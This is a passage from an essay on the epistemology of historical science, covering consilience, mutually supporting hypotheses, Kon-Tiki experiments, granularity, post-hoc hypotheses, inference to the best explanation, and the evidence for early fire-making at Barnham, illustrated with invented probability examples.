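Forber and Griffith (2011), in *Historical Reconstruction*, argue that independent lines of evidence are the main source of support for claims about the deep past. They disagree with Cleland's emphasis on smoking guns. Any single trace bears on an ancient event only through a chain of auxiliary assumptions, and some of these are usually weak, which limits how much one trace can establish. If several traces lead to the same conclusion through different assumptions, a mistake in one assumption does not remove the support from the other traces. Forber and Griffith therefore consider two lines of evidence more independent the fewer auxiliary assumptions they share. They call agreement between independent lines of evidence "consilience", a term from the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell.

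Agreement between traces is most convincing when they give the same number. If a meteorite caused the end-Cretaceous iridium layer, different ways of estimating the meteorite's size should agree. The amount of iridium indicated a diameter between 6.6 and 14 kilometres, and the thickness of the clay indicated 7.5 kilometres. These two estimates are only partly independent, because both assume a figure for how much of the meteorite's material stayed in the upper atmosphere and assume that nothing has altered the clay since. The crater provided a better check because it gives an estimate that doesn't use the clay at all. Craters are about twenty times as wide as the objects that made them, so a crater 175 to 180 kilometres across implies a diameter of about 9 kilometres.

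Agreement between numerical estimates is good evidence because they could have disagreed in so many ways. If the hypothesis were false and each estimate were equally likely to be any of ten sizes, three independent estimates would agree only one time in a hundred. Agreement counts as evidence only if the estimates are sensitive to the traces, as Forber and Griffith also require. A method that gave 10 kilometres whatever the clay contained would add no support by agreeing with the others.

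An error in a shared method affects some conclusions more than others. Researchers used the same argon method to date the crater to 64.98 million years ago and the glassy droplets in the clay to 65.01 million. If the method made everything look 1% too old, both dates would be wrong but would still match. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the crater and the droplets are the same age, but it does little to confirm that the impact happened 65 million years ago.

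The disagreement with Cleland may be smaller than it looks. Currie (2016), in *Hot-Blooded Gluttons*, reports that she has since described a smoking gun as a capstone, meaning that a trace counts as a smoking gun only in combination with the rest of the evidence. The multiplication rule supports Forber and Griffith's view that a trace can become a smoking gun partly because of when it was found. Three traces that each favour a hypothesis by 3 to 1 together favour it by 27 to 1 in any order, but people will remember the third as decisive. A single trace that favours one hypothesis by 1,000 to 1 does not depend on timing in this way, but it is unclear how often anyone can trust the auxiliary assumptions enough to claim such a ratio.

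Forber and Griffith admit that their conditions are strict. They think the evidence for the impact meets them, but the evidence that the impact caused nearly all the extinctions does not.

### What the sauropods ate

Both accounts focus on links between past events and present traces. Currie argues that scientists also rely on links between one past fact and another, and his main example is whether sauropods were warm-blooded.

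The best evidence that sauropods were warm-blooded comes from their bones, which indicate that a hatchling weighing 5 kilograms grew to 10,000 times that weight in about twenty years. That seems impossible for a cold-blooded animal. But warm-blooded animals need a lot of food, and a five-tonne African elephant already spends sixteen hours a day browsing. A fifty-tonne sauropod would not have had enough hours in the day to feed itself that way. If sauropods were warm-blooded, they must have taken in food much more efficiently than elephants do.

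The biologists Martin Sander and Marcus Clauss suggested that a long neck let a sauropod reach a lot of leaves without moving its enormous body, and that it saved time by swallowing them without chewing. Since it didn't chew, it didn't need a big head full of grinding teeth, which would have been hard to support on such a neck. Digesting unchewed food takes a very large gut, and a huge body had room for one. Some of the evidence for this explanation doesn't depend on body temperature. For example, researchers calculated how much energy a longer neck would save, and others fermented living relatives of Jurassic plants to estimate how nutritious the Jurassic plants were.

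Currie calls the hypotheses mutually supporting because sauropods are more likely to have been warm-blooded if they were highly efficient feeders, and vice versa. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had a 95% chance of being highly efficient feeders if they were warm-blooded and a 40% chance if they weren't. If the probability of warm blood starts at 50%, the probability of efficient feeding is about 68%. If evidence from the bones then favours warm blood by 9 to 1, the probability of warm blood rises to 90%, and that of efficient feeding rises to about 90%, without any new evidence about how sauropods ate.

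Treating the higher probability of efficient feeding as a further reason to believe in warm blood would be a mistake, because it would count the evidence from the bones twice. New evidence about feeding, however, could make warm blood more probable. If a study of sauropod necks favoured efficient feeding by 4 to 1, and bore on body temperature only through feeding, it would favour warm blood by 1.75 to 1 and raise its probability from 90% to 94%. The study would favour warm blood less strongly than efficient feeding because efficient feeding is only moderately good evidence of warm blood.

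This suggests that coherence between hypotheses can be more than consistency, though it doesn't produce evidence of its own. Two hypotheses are consistent if they can both be true. "Sauropods were warm-blooded" is consistent with "sauropods were green", but neither makes the other more probable. Warm blood and efficient feeding do affect each other's probability, and we think so because of physiologists' work on living animals. Coherence of this kind can pass evidence from one hypothesis to another. But a good historical novel can be perfectly coherent without giving us any reason to believe it. Currie mostly seems to agree. He describes dependencies as a conduit for evidence and says he isn't committed to the power of coherence as such.

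The bones are still traces, so Cleland or Forber and Griffith could simply add them to their lists. Currie replies that their accounts are supposed to explain how scientists succeed, and that in cases like this success depends largely on the link between past facts. That is a fair point about method, but the likelihoods work the same way whether the link runs from past to present or between two past facts. Currie and Turner, in *Introduction*, conclude that the smoking-gun and consilience accounts are each partly right and that historical science has no single method.

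### Kon-Tiki experiments

The numbers for the sauropods depend on the assumption that a warm-blooded giant could have found enough food. Sometimes such an assumption is the main point in dispute, and an experiment can test it.

In 1947 the Norwegian explorer Thor Heyerdahl set out from Peru on a balsa-wood raft, the *Kon-Tiki*. He believed that people from South America had settled Polynesia by drifting there. One of the strongest objections was that the ancient Peruvians had only balsa rafts, which most experts thought could not survive the crossing. The *Kon-Tiki* reached Polynesia. In *Kon-Tiki Experiments*, Novick, Currie and colleagues use the raft's name for any experiment that tests whether a proposed cause can produce a certain effect, usually so that scientists can apply the result to something they can't experiment on.

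The hypothesis that ancient Peruvians settled Polynesia by raft involves three claims about the cause. The first is that it existed, and nobody doubted that ancient Peruvians had rafts. The second is that it was competent, meaning the rafts could make the crossing. The third is that it was responsible, meaning people did cross on them and settle the islands. Heyerdahl established the second claim and, at least in his popular writing, seems to have taken it to establish the third. Anthropologists were not persuaded, because the languages and material culture of Polynesia still pointed to settlement from Asia. More recent genetic evidence does support some contact between Polynesians and South Americans, but it doesn't show that South Americans settled the islands, and the contact may not have involved rafts.

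The likelihoods show what the voyage changed. Take the hypothesis that rafts drifted out from Peru, and suppose that if they were capable of the crossing, the probability that people would have settled the islands is 0.5. If experts before 1947 gave the rafts a 1% chance of being capable, the probability of settled islands on this hypothesis was 0.005, and afterwards it was 0.5. Suppose that it was 0.5 all along on the hypothesis that canoes came from Asia. The mere fact that people live on the islands then used to favour Asia by 100 to 1, and now favours neither hypothesis. The voyage did nothing to the other factors in the product. If the languages and artefacts favoured Asia by 1,000 to 1 before Heyerdahl sailed, they still did when he landed. (All of these numbers are invented.)

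A single success is also only modest evidence of how often rafts would arrive, because it is just four times as likely if 80% of them survive the trip as if 20% do. Later computer simulations suggested that chance drifting was unlikely to have spread people so widely across the Pacific.

These simulations also counted against Andrew Sharp's view. Sharp accepted that the settlers came from Asia, but he doubted that they could navigate such distances and thought that they too had mostly drifted. His challenge led to more voyages. In 1965 a sailor named David Lewis (not the philosopher) crossed part of the Pacific in a modern catamaran using traditional navigation. In 1976 a reconstructed double canoe, the *Hokule'a*, sailed about 2,500 miles between Hawaii and Tahiti under the navigator Mau Piailug. Lewis was more careful in his conclusions than Heyerdahl. He wrote that he had done nothing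 to prove that the old Maori made long deliberate voyages, but had shown that their methods were accurate enough to make the voyages in their traditions feasible.

If the *Kon-Tiki* had sunk, that wouldn't have shown much either, since one raft can sink through bad luck. Failure is more informative when luck plays a smaller part. Elizabeth Raff and her colleagues tested whether some fossils more than 580 million years old, from Doushantuo in China, could be animal embryos. Dead marine embryos normally decompose within hours, which seemed much too fast for them to fossilize. Raff's team put sea urchin embryos in water without oxygen and with chemicals that suppress decay. Early embryos kept their shape for three weeks, but hatched ones were not preserved at all. The first result removed an objection to the embryo hypothesis without showing that the fossils were embryos. The second counted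 directly against claims that the same rocks contain fossil larvae, because larvae that couldn't be preserved couldn't have left those fossils, provided that the conditions in the experiment were realistic.

### Optimism about the deep past

Currie's *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018) uses dependencies, analogies and simulations to argue for general optimism about historical science. His *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences* (2019) sums up the opposing pessimist argument that most claims about the past will remain poorly supported, because all inferences about the past depend on traces and traces usually provide too little support.

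Currie denies both premises. Scientists aren't limited to traces, because they can also use links between past facts, compare similar cases and run simulations. And anyone who assumes the traces won't improve is betting against scientists' ingenuity, when nobody can say in advance what will turn out to be relevant. Currie argues that if these strategies work even where traces are poor, we should expect them to work where traces are better.

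A researcher can be optimistic in this sense about a hypothesis without believing it. Currie is confident that people were the main reason the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, went extinct about 600 years ago. He thinks people were probably not responsible for the loss of large animals across most of the world during the Pleistocene, but he is optimistic about how much scientists will learn by investigating whether they were.

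In a symposium on Adrian Currie's book, one of several objections came from the philosopher Joyce Havstad, who defends agnosticism about whether historical science tends to do well or badly. She had raised the problem in a review on the blog Extinct, *Adrian Currie's "Rock, Bone, and Ruin"*. Currie compares traces to the ripples from a pebble thrown into a pond, and imagines someone photographing them as they spread and fade. Havstad points out that usually nobody is there to take photographs. Without them, nobody could reconstruct the ripples from most of the stones on the bottom, and a bubble that lands on the water and bursts may leave no trace. We don't know how many past events left so little evidence, or how much those events mattered.

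Currie answers that information is completely destroyed only in closed systems, which are rare in nature. He adds that a science of pebbles and ponds would make progress if anyone cared enough to develop one. His first point has the same weakness as Cleland's appeal to overdetermination, since information that survives may still be unusable. His better reply, which borrows Turner's point about bets, is that scientists and their funders can't simply withhold judgement. But he acknowledges that an agnostic could still spread the money over many questions.

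Currie reports an objection from Leonard Finkelman about the dependencies themselves. We can infer from moa skeletons that moa had feathers, because the skeletons are clearly those of birds. But before palaeontologists found enough fossils of *Tiktaalik*, a fish with some features of land animals, they couldn't infer its forelimbs from the rest of its body in the same way. Finkelman concludes that Currie's optimism depends on finding more fossils. Currie replies that scientists can also learn dependencies by re-examining old specimens with new techniques, or by modelling how bodies work. This is plausible, but it doesn't help if the specimens lack the relevant part and scientists have nothing to check the models against.

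Alison Wylie questioned the sharp line between traces and other evidence. Currie defends it with an example that also depends on the independence condition. Kiwis forage at night by smell and touch, as many nocturnal mammals do, and biologists use the similarity as evidence that these senses suit life on a dark forest floor. They first have to check that kiwis and the mammals evolved the trait separately. If both had inherited it from a common ancestor, the evidence would be closer to one case than two.

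Turner objected that Currie had praised speculation without considering its dangers, such as reinforcing existing prejudices or misleading museum visitors about how much is known. Currie largely accepts this. He also accepts that his optimism is imprecise, since he expects scientists to discover a great deal about the past but can't say what. That optimism might encourage a foundation deciding whether to support palaeontology, but it gives much less guidance to a palaeontologist deciding whether to spend ten years studying the sail of *Dimetrodon*. The sail's function is still disputed, and Currie says he isn't sure whether scientists will settle it.

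## When an explanation claims more than its traces support

Any explanation of what the sail of *Dimetrodon* was for goes beyond the fossils. Most interesting explanations of the past go beyond their evidence at some point, and that point can be hard to notice.

In the early nineteenth century, 78 chessmen turned up on the Scottish island of Lewis, most made of walrus ivory. Currie and Sterelny's *In defence of story-telling* discusses a history of the chessmen by Nancy Marie Brown. She argues that the carver was Margret the Adroit, an Icelandic craftswoman who appears in the saga of a medieval bishop.

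Suppose we keep the rest of Brown's account but put another skilled Icelander of the same generation in Margret's place. The chessmen are no less probable on the altered account. An explanation outruns its data, in this sense, when someone could replace part of it with a serious rival without making the traces less probable. In symbols, if the explanation consists of A and B, it outruns the evidence E when there is a serious alternative to B, call it C, such that

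P(E|A and C) ≥ P(E|A and B)

The alternative has to be serious. If Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago counted, every explanation of the past would claim more than its traces support. An explanation with this fault can still be true, and new evidence can remove the fault. If chemists matched the ivory to a piece that Margret certainly carved, the traces would be less probable under an explanation that named a different carver.

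### What detail costs

Adding Margret also makes the account less probable than it was without her. The probability that two claims are both true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

Since P(B|A) can't be more than 1, P(A and B) is never greater than P(A). If there is a 50% chance that the carver worked in Iceland, and a 40% chance that an Icelandic carver would have been Margret, the chance that Margret carved the chessmen in Iceland is 20%. (These numbers are invented.) Each further detail can lower the probability more, so a story with ten details, each 90% probable given the ones before it, has a probability of about 35%.

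Detailed stories can nevertheless feel better supported. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how probable it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though both events happening can't be more probable than one of them happening. The invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine by giving a reason for it. The causes given in a historical narrative can have the same effect on readers.

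A better reason for the feeling is that detail sometimes improves the fit with the traces. In the earlier example of the cracked rock, the cracks had a probability of 0.8 after a campfire and 0.95 after a long, hot one. On a hillside where the prior for a campfire is 10% and four in five campfires are long and hot, the cracks raise the probability of a long, hot campfire from 8% to 17.3%, and of any campfire from 10% to 18.2%. The detailed claim gains proportionally more, but it can't become more probable than the plain one, because every long, hot campfire is a campfire.

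### Granularity

*Overdetermination, underdetermination, and epistemic granularity in the historical sciences* (Malaterre, 2024) uses "granularity" to mean the level of detail in a claim about the past and in the reasoning behind it. Malaterre thinks granularity underlies the dispute between optimists and pessimists about historical science. In his model, researchers justify a historical claim by working back from traces to an inferred state of affairs. They rely on theories for dating the traces and for reconstructing the information in them. Natural processes have created, preserved, modified and destroyed that information.

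Every part of this model has its own level of detail. A date accurate to within fifty years might place the chessmen in the right century but couldn't distinguish Margret from her teacher. The same traces can therefore be more than enough for a coarse claim but too few for a finer one. This may explain part of the disagreement between Cleland and Turner. Cleland's main example is the coarse claim that a large meteorite struck the Earth, while Turner prefers questions such as exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive at the time. They could both be right about their own examples. Researchers would still have to find out how fine a claim a particular set of traces can support.

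Palaeontologists name tracks and skeletons under separate systems, so they can classify a track without guessing which species made it. Currie and Sterelny describe a trackway that a swimming theropod left when the tips of its claws touched the riverbed. The researchers who studied it assigned it to *Characichnos*, a type of track, without naming the species that made it.

### The avocado

An avocado's pit is so big that few wild animals in its native range could swallow it. According to a popular explanation, the fruit is adapted to much larger animals that died out more than 10,000 years ago. They would have eaten it whole and deposited the seed elsewhere. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Avocado Should Have Gone the Way of the Dodo* quotes the science writer Connie Barlow, who gives ground sloths as an example. Other people favour gomphotheres, extinct relatives of elephants.

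The general idea comes from Janzen and Martin (1982), in *Neotropical Anachronisms*. Their main example was a Costa Rican palm. Up to 5,000 of its fruits can pile up under one tree in a month, and most of the seeds die there. They listed at least 39 other trees and shrubs in one province with similarly puzzling fruit, much of which rots where it falls unless horses, pigs or cattle eat it. They also noted that in the hills of southern Sonora, Mexico, none of 32 prominent woody species on the steep, rocky slopes has fruit suited to large mammals, but several species on the adjacent flat ground do.

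This pattern favours large mammals over small animals and birds, which can manage a steep slope. It does nothing to distinguish sloths from gomphotheres. The size of the avocado's pit has the same limitation, as some invented numbers show:

| Main disperser of the wild avocado | Prior | Probability of such a large pit | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomphotheres | 30% | 0.5 | 44% |
| Ground sloths | 30% | 0.5 | 44% |
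| Smaller animals | 40% | 0.1 | 12% |

The pit raises the probability of the coarse claim, that the main disperser was a large extinct animal, from 60% to 88%. The two finer claims were equally probable before the pit was considered and still are. Concluding from the pit that sloths spread the avocado therefore goes further than the evidence supports, even if the coarse claim is right.

Evidence about what the animals ate could distinguish between them. Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The disappearance of mastodons still threatens the native forests of South America* (2025) describes a study of 96 fossil teeth of the gomphothere *Notiomastodon* from southern Chile. The researchers found starch and plant tissue typical of fleshy fruits, such as those of the Chilean palm. Nobody has comparable evidence for avocados. The university says the study proved Janzen and Martin's hypothesis, which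 goes too far. Food remains on teeth show that an animal ate fruit, but not that the seeds survived or that the fruit had evolved to attract that animal.

The teeth are still slight evidence for gomphotheres, since an animal that ate one large fruit is more likely to have eaten another. The lack of similar evidence for sloths is a weaker argument against them than it seems. Kurre and DeSantis (2025), in *Lost giants, lost functions*, explain that sloth teeth have no enamel, so their chemistry is more likely to have changed in the ground. Simulations haven't helped much to distinguish the two either. Agência FAPESP reports that one team estimated how far both kinds of animal would have carried seeds by extrapolating from body mass, but the largest sloths weighed about as much as the gomphotheres.

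The bigger problem is that people have changed the avocado. At the El Gigante rock shelter in Honduras, archaeologists have found avocado remains from most of the last 11,000 years. Smithsonian Magazine's *New Study Reveals How Humans Cultivated Avocados Over Thousands of Years* reports that the oldest pits were small. From about 7,500 years ago they became consistently larger, apparently because people were tending the trees to get bigger fruit. The size of the pit in a shop-bought avocado is therefore partly an effect of farming, which makes it the wrong trace to start from. IFLScience's *South American Forests Are Still Missing Their Mastodons 10,000 Years Later* concludes that Janzen and Martin's idea is sound but that the avocado may be a bad example of it.

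Even the small early pits don't refute the coarse claim. Fruit can evolve quickly once the large animals that spread its seeds are gone, so the wild avocado might have shrunk before anyone at El Gigante ate one. To find out, researchers would need avocado pits from before the extinctions.

### Fitting a hypothesis after the fact

The suggestion that the fruit had already shrunk may be true, but it also conveniently explains why the oldest pits were small. Large pits would have supported the claim that large animals spread the avocado. A hypothesis that people can adjust in this way will fit whatever they find.

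Suppose a cliff has ten layers, and a fossil species disappears somewhere in it. One geologist thinks the flood that left layer four killed the species, which gives a probability of 0.6 that the last fossil is in that layer. Another thinks only that some disaster killed it at some point, which gives each layer a probability of 0.1. (All the numbers are invented.) If the last fossil is in layer four, that favours the flood hypothesis over the vaguer one by 6 to 1.

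The second geologist may now reply that the disaster struck while layer four was forming. This adjusted hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, but it is only one of ten versions that were equally probable beforehand. If the two original hypotheses each had a prior of 50%, the adjusted version had a prior of 5%. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the flood and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the adjusted version, so the odds are again 6 to 1 in favor of the flood.

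Likelihoods alone would favour the adjusted version, by 1 to 0.6. Likelihoodists who won't use priors need another way to avoid this result. They can compare the hypotheses as they stood before the adjustment, or ask for independent evidence that a disaster struck at layer four.

The flood hypothesis gained its advantage from a prediction that could have failed. It gave the other nine layers a combined probability of only 0.4, or about 0.044 each, so a last fossil in layer seven would have counted against it by more than 2 to 1.

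*Explanatory Arguments*, a textbook chapter, recommends more suspicion of explanations that come after the evidence, "but for psychological, not logical, reasons". It compares Edmond Halley, who used Newton's physics to predict the return of a comet decades in advance, with a detective who starts from fingerprints and works back to the butler. The advice seems right, and it fits the case of Ward's ammonites. When we already know what happened, it is hard to say honestly what a hypothesis would have led us to expect. A prediction made in advance records that expectation before we know the outcome.

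A fixed definition can partly serve the same purpose. If any large or odd fruit can count as adapted to extinct giant animals, the hypothesis can't fail. In *Seed Dispersal Anachronisms*, Guimarães, Galetti and Jordano (2008) used studies of the fruits that elephants eat to set limits. A fleshy fruit qualified if it was 4 to 10 centimetres across with no more than five large seeds, or over 10 centimetres across with many small ones. They then compared 103 species that met this definition.

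### Inference to the best explanation

Some people would defend the sloth or gomphothere hypothesis more directly, by saying that we should believe it because it explains the fruit so well. This is inference to the best explanation, the rule that we should accept the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. If we follow this rule, we can end up accepting a false hypothesis because we haven't considered the true one. Philosophers also disagree about whether explaining something well is a reason for belief at all.

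Inference to the best explanation would be a trivial rule if "best" only meant "most probable". Peter Lipton, its best-known defender, distinguished the likeliest explanation from the loveliest, the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. A conspiracy theory, for example, may be lovely because it ties together every odd detail of an event, yet still be very improbable. But Lipton argued that loveliness is generally a guide to likeliness. People are bad at calculating with priors and likelihoods, and he thought that asking how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence helps them estimate both. On this view, inference to the best explanation works alongside Bayes's theorem.

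Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, argue that it adds nothing. Let X be the claim that H would explain E if both were true. Their thesis is that once we know E, learning X makes no difference:

P(H|E and X) = P(H|E)

They defend it with an example. Suppose doctors examine many people who developed lung cancer after the age of 50, and find that 60% (an invented figure) had smoked at least 10,000 cigarettes before then. If all you know about a man is that he developed lung cancer after 50, the probability that he smoked that much is 60%. The statistician R. A. Fisher once suggested that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and that a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. The man's smoking explains his cancer if Fisher was wrong, but not if Fisher was right. The probability that the man smoked that much is 60% either way, because it comes from the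 records.

Roche and Sober apply the same argument to most priors, since these are the posteriors of earlier evidence. For a prior that rests on no observations, they ask how anyone could know whether the hypothesis is explanatory. Heavy smoking, for example, would explain a lot if the man got lung cancer and very little if he didn't. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had earlier argued that anyone who adds a bonus for good explanations to the result of Bayes's theorem can end up accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

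McCain and Poston reply in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations* that explanations make a probability more stable. They imagine that Tom and Sally watch someone draw balls from a collection of 1,000. After five blue balls and five red ones, both think the next ball has a 50% chance of being blue. Sally also knows that the balls are stable only when there are equal numbers of each colour. A run of blue balls should make Tom revise his estimate much more than Sally revises hers. This is true, but a reliable label reading "500 blue, 500 red" would have the same effect without explaining anything. Roche and Sober (2014) continue to defend their thesis against this reply in *Explanatoriness and evidence*.

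A stronger objection is that the smoking example comes with records that historical scientists usually lack. A doctor who has never seen figures on smoking and cancer should become more confident that her patient with lung cancer smoked if she learns that smoking causes the disease. Roche and Sober could answer that she has learned something about the likelihoods, since the cancer is more probable if he smoked. But that is close to what Lipton had in mind. Nobody has a table of how often large fruits had gomphotheres as dispersers, so biologists have to estimate the likelihoods from what they know about guts, seeds and teeth.

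Cabrera (2018), in *Why It's Irrelevant Whether Explanatoriness Is Evidentially Irrelevant*, argues that inference to the best explanation could be compatible with Bayesianism even if Roche and Sober are right. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, goes further, maintaining that explanatoriness does play a special part in confirmation. For historical hypotheses, the most defensible position seems to be that thinking about explanations helps people estimate likelihoods, but that a good explanation deserves no extra credence once they have done so. Giving it extra credence would count the same evidence twice and would tend to reward added detail, since a story about sloths is more satisfying than one about some large animal.

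### Just-so stories

Cleland thinks a narrative of the past is little more than a just-so story if it draws its explanatory power mainly from its coherence and continuity, without evidence. The term comes from Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, in one of which the elephant got its trunk because a crocodile pulled its nose. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a similar complaint in 1979, that their colleagues invented stories about what traits were for and accepted them too easily.

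*How to approach the study of syndromes in macroevolution and ecology* argues that biologists go beyond their evidence when they explain some fruits as adaptations for seed dispersal by giant animals that are now extinct. It cites experiments with the Osage orange, a large North American fruit that people often give as a typical case. Its seeds didn't survive passing through a horse, and they germinated less often after passing through an elephant. Seeds of the American persimmon, another supposed case, germinated after passing through raccoons and coyotes, so the persimmon may not have needed giant animals to disperse its seeds.

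These results count against two popular examples, but they show that the general hypothesis is more than a story, because people could test it. A defender who replied that a gomphothere's gut was gentler than an elephant's would be making another adjustment after the fact, unless separate evidence supported the claim.

Currie and Sterelny accept that stories can be seductive, but they deny that speculation is a fault in itself. They call it idle when it doesn't lead to further research. One example is the proposal that sauropods switched between warm and cold blood as they grew up, which would solve several puzzles but hadn't led to new studies. Productive speculation helps researchers work out where to look. One team had to guess at a sauropod's muscles to build a computer simulation of it, and the simulation then predicted how sauropods walked. Existing trackways could then be used to test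 the prediction, and they supported it.

Currie and Sterelny also argue that a coherent narrative is harder to construct than critics suppose. A history of how life returned to the island of Krakatoa after the eruption of 1883 can't have herbivores arriving before plants, and each species must have lived nearby and had some way of crossing the water. Putting events in order can also reveal mistakes that are easy to miss when models are considered separately. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis modelled how early humans might have begun to punish freeloaders. In their model, people punish only when enough others signal that they will join in. Currie and Sterelny object that such signalling would probably evolve only in groups that already cooperated well, but punishment was supposed to help explain cooperation.

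Brown's account of the chessmen meets many constraints of this kind. Few people in the medieval North Atlantic could carve walrus ivory so well, Iceland was important in the ivory trade from Greenland, and Margret's bishop spent money on beautiful things. These facts make Margret a better candidate than a random Icelander, but they count much less against the rival view, held by many specialists, that the chessmen came from a workshop in Trondheim, Norway. Currie and Sterelny call Brown's reconstruction far from certain. They value it partly because it suggests further work, such as chemical tests of the ivory and comparisons with other pieces that Margret may have carved.

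This is a good defence of proposing such narratives, but not of believing them. Currie says as much when he argues that the value of a speculative hypothesis depends on the routes to new knowledge it opens, not on how likely it is to be true. He answers Turner's worry about misleading museum visitors by suggesting that museums colour a skeleton's inferred bones differently from its discovered ones.

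## What burnt rock and clay can show

An archaeologist who finds a patch of red clay among stone tools can make at least four claims about it. Each claim in this table includes the ones above it, so each is harder to establish.

| Claim | Main rival | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Something heated the clay | Iron in the soil stained it without any heat | Mineral changes that need high temperatures |
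| The heating happened where the clay lies now | Water carried burnt clay there from somewhere else | An unbroken burnt patch with unheated soil around it |
| People kept the fire | A wildfire passed through | Repeated burning on one small spot, or burning where no wildfire could reach |
| People lit the fire themselves | People took burning wood from a wildfire | Fire-making tools, such as flints with wear from striking sparks |

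Keeping a fire means feeding it and controlling where it burns, whatever its source. Whether people lit it is the hardest question, because a fire heats clay in the same way however it started. The burnt clay is about equally probable whether people struck the fire from flint or carried it in on a branch, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is about 1.

### Red silt at Barnham

*Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) argues for all four claims at Barnham, a disused clay pit in Suffolk, England. During a warm period just over 400,000 years ago, a pond there filled with sediment and dried out, and soil formed on top. The excavators found a patch of reddened silt in that soil, about 55 by 30 centimetres and up to 8 centimetres thick. Commercial digging had already removed part of it. Before this discovery, the oldest direct evidence of fire-making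 was about 50,000 years old and came from France.

Water moving through soil can redden it by altering the iron, so the team had to show that heat had reddened this soil. Under the microscope, they saw that the red colour came from haematite, a mineral that forms when iron-rich sediment gets hot enough. The haematite was spread evenly through the silt, while an orange stain from ordinary oxidation followed the channels and pores. Clay absorbs infrared light differently as it gets hotter, so the team also measured the absorption of nine samples from the soil and compared them with ordinary silt from the site that they had heated to known temperatures. Five of the nine samples had clearly been through a fire, some at more than 750 °C, and the other four showed no sign of heating.

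The even spread of the haematite also suggests that the silt burned where it lies, and samples from just outside the patch showed no heating. The stone tools support this. Heat had cracked, reddened or flaked 76% of the artefacts in this part of the site, including four handaxes. One handaxe had shattered, and the excavators found 25 pieces that fit together, all within an area 35 centimetres across. If a stream had carried them there, it would probably have scattered them.

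None of this rules out a wildfire, which could have burned over tools that people had dropped years earlier. A wildfire can also heat one small spot for a long time if it reaches a dead stump. Signs of repeated burning would be stronger evidence, so the team looked for them in the silt's magnetism. Heat creates tiny magnetic grains, and their number and size depend on the temperature and the number of fires. When the researchers heated local silt in a laboratory, the closest match to the red patch came after 12 or more heatings of four hours each.

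That sounds like a hearth that people returned to, but the ancient silt did not fully match the laboratory samples. It was much less magnetic, perhaps because unheated clay had since washed into it. Davis and colleagues conclude only that the silt was heated briefly an "indeterminate number" of times.

The other evidence against a wildfire comes from polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, chemicals that burning wood gives off. The lighter ones travel far in smoke, while the heavier ones tend to settle near the fire. Wildfires leave mostly light ones. Of nine samples, only the one from the red patch contained more heavy compounds than light ones, as samples from known hearths do. This is good evidence of a hot wood fire close by, though it comes from a single sample.

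At Beeches Pit, 10 kilometres from Barnham, archaeologists have identified at least three layers of burning from the same warm period, with probable hearths. If people in the area were already using fire, the prior probability of a hearth at Barnham should be higher.

Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, point out that wildfire could explain burning at an open-air site but not deep inside a cave. They were discussing much older sites in Africa, but Barnham was also in the open. They also cite John Gowlett and colleagues, who think the best evidence for early fire use combines stone tools, butchered bones and repeated burning in the same place. Barnham has the tools and probably the repeated burning. It has no burnt bones by the red patch, but their absence is only weak evidence against fire use, because the soil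 there has lost its calcium carbonate and bone would not have lasted.

### Two pieces of pyrite

Almost all the evidence that people lit the fire comes from two small fragments of iron pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck against flint. People in many parts of the world have started fires this way. The fragments had long since oxidised, but their crystal structure was still recognisable.

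Davis and colleagues argue that the pyrite came from outside the area. Geologists had identified more than 121,000 stones from gravels in the region, including over 33,000 from around Barnham, and none was pyrite. If one stone in 11,000 near Barnham had been pyrite, and the stones were independent samples, the chance of finding none in 33,000 would have been about 5%. The soil that contained the pyrite also had few stones of any kind.

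This is strong evidence that pyrite was rare, but not that it was absent. Pyrite breaks down in air and water, so the gravels may once have contained more. The chalk layer most likely to contain it lies about 70 metres below Barnham, but a geological survey recorded pyrite in a quarry 12 kilometres away. Glaciers could also have brought pieces up, and a river might later have exposed them. In the Natural History Museum's *Earliest fire making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England*, Simon Parfitt, one of the paper's authors, goes further than the paper. He says that pyrite "doesn't occur naturally in that landscape" and that its presence shows people could make fire at will.

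A bigger weakness is that neither piece was found at the red silt, the one place with good evidence for a hearth. One came from about 45 metres away, where there was plenty of heated flint but no definite heated soil. The other lay on the surface of the old soil in a different part of the pit, and may have moved.

Even if people brought the pyrite to Barnham, they might have picked up an unusual stone for some reason other than making fire. Wear from striking would help to settle this. The earlier evidence from France consists of a few dozen Neanderthal handaxes with wear like that on modern tools struck with pyrite, but Davis and colleagues describe no such wear on the finds from Barnham. Fire-making still seems to me the best explanation of the pyrite, because people in later periods are known to have carried it for that purpose, and this pyrite was found at a site with a lot of burning.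 But this inference is much less direct than the one from infrared measurements to heat.

Public accounts of the discovery differ in how much they claim. The University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025) treats fire-making as established. Metcalfe's *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making* (2025) says archaeologists have found what "may be" the earliest evidence of it, which is closer to what the finds support.

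### Multiplying the steps

Some invented numbers show how quickly confidence can fall between the first claim and the last. Leaving the pyrite aside for now, suppose that:

- the probability that something heated the silt is 0.95;
- if something did, the probability that it happened in place is 0.9;
- if it happened in place, the probability that people kept the fire is 0.8;
- if people kept the fire, the probability that they lit it is 0.5.

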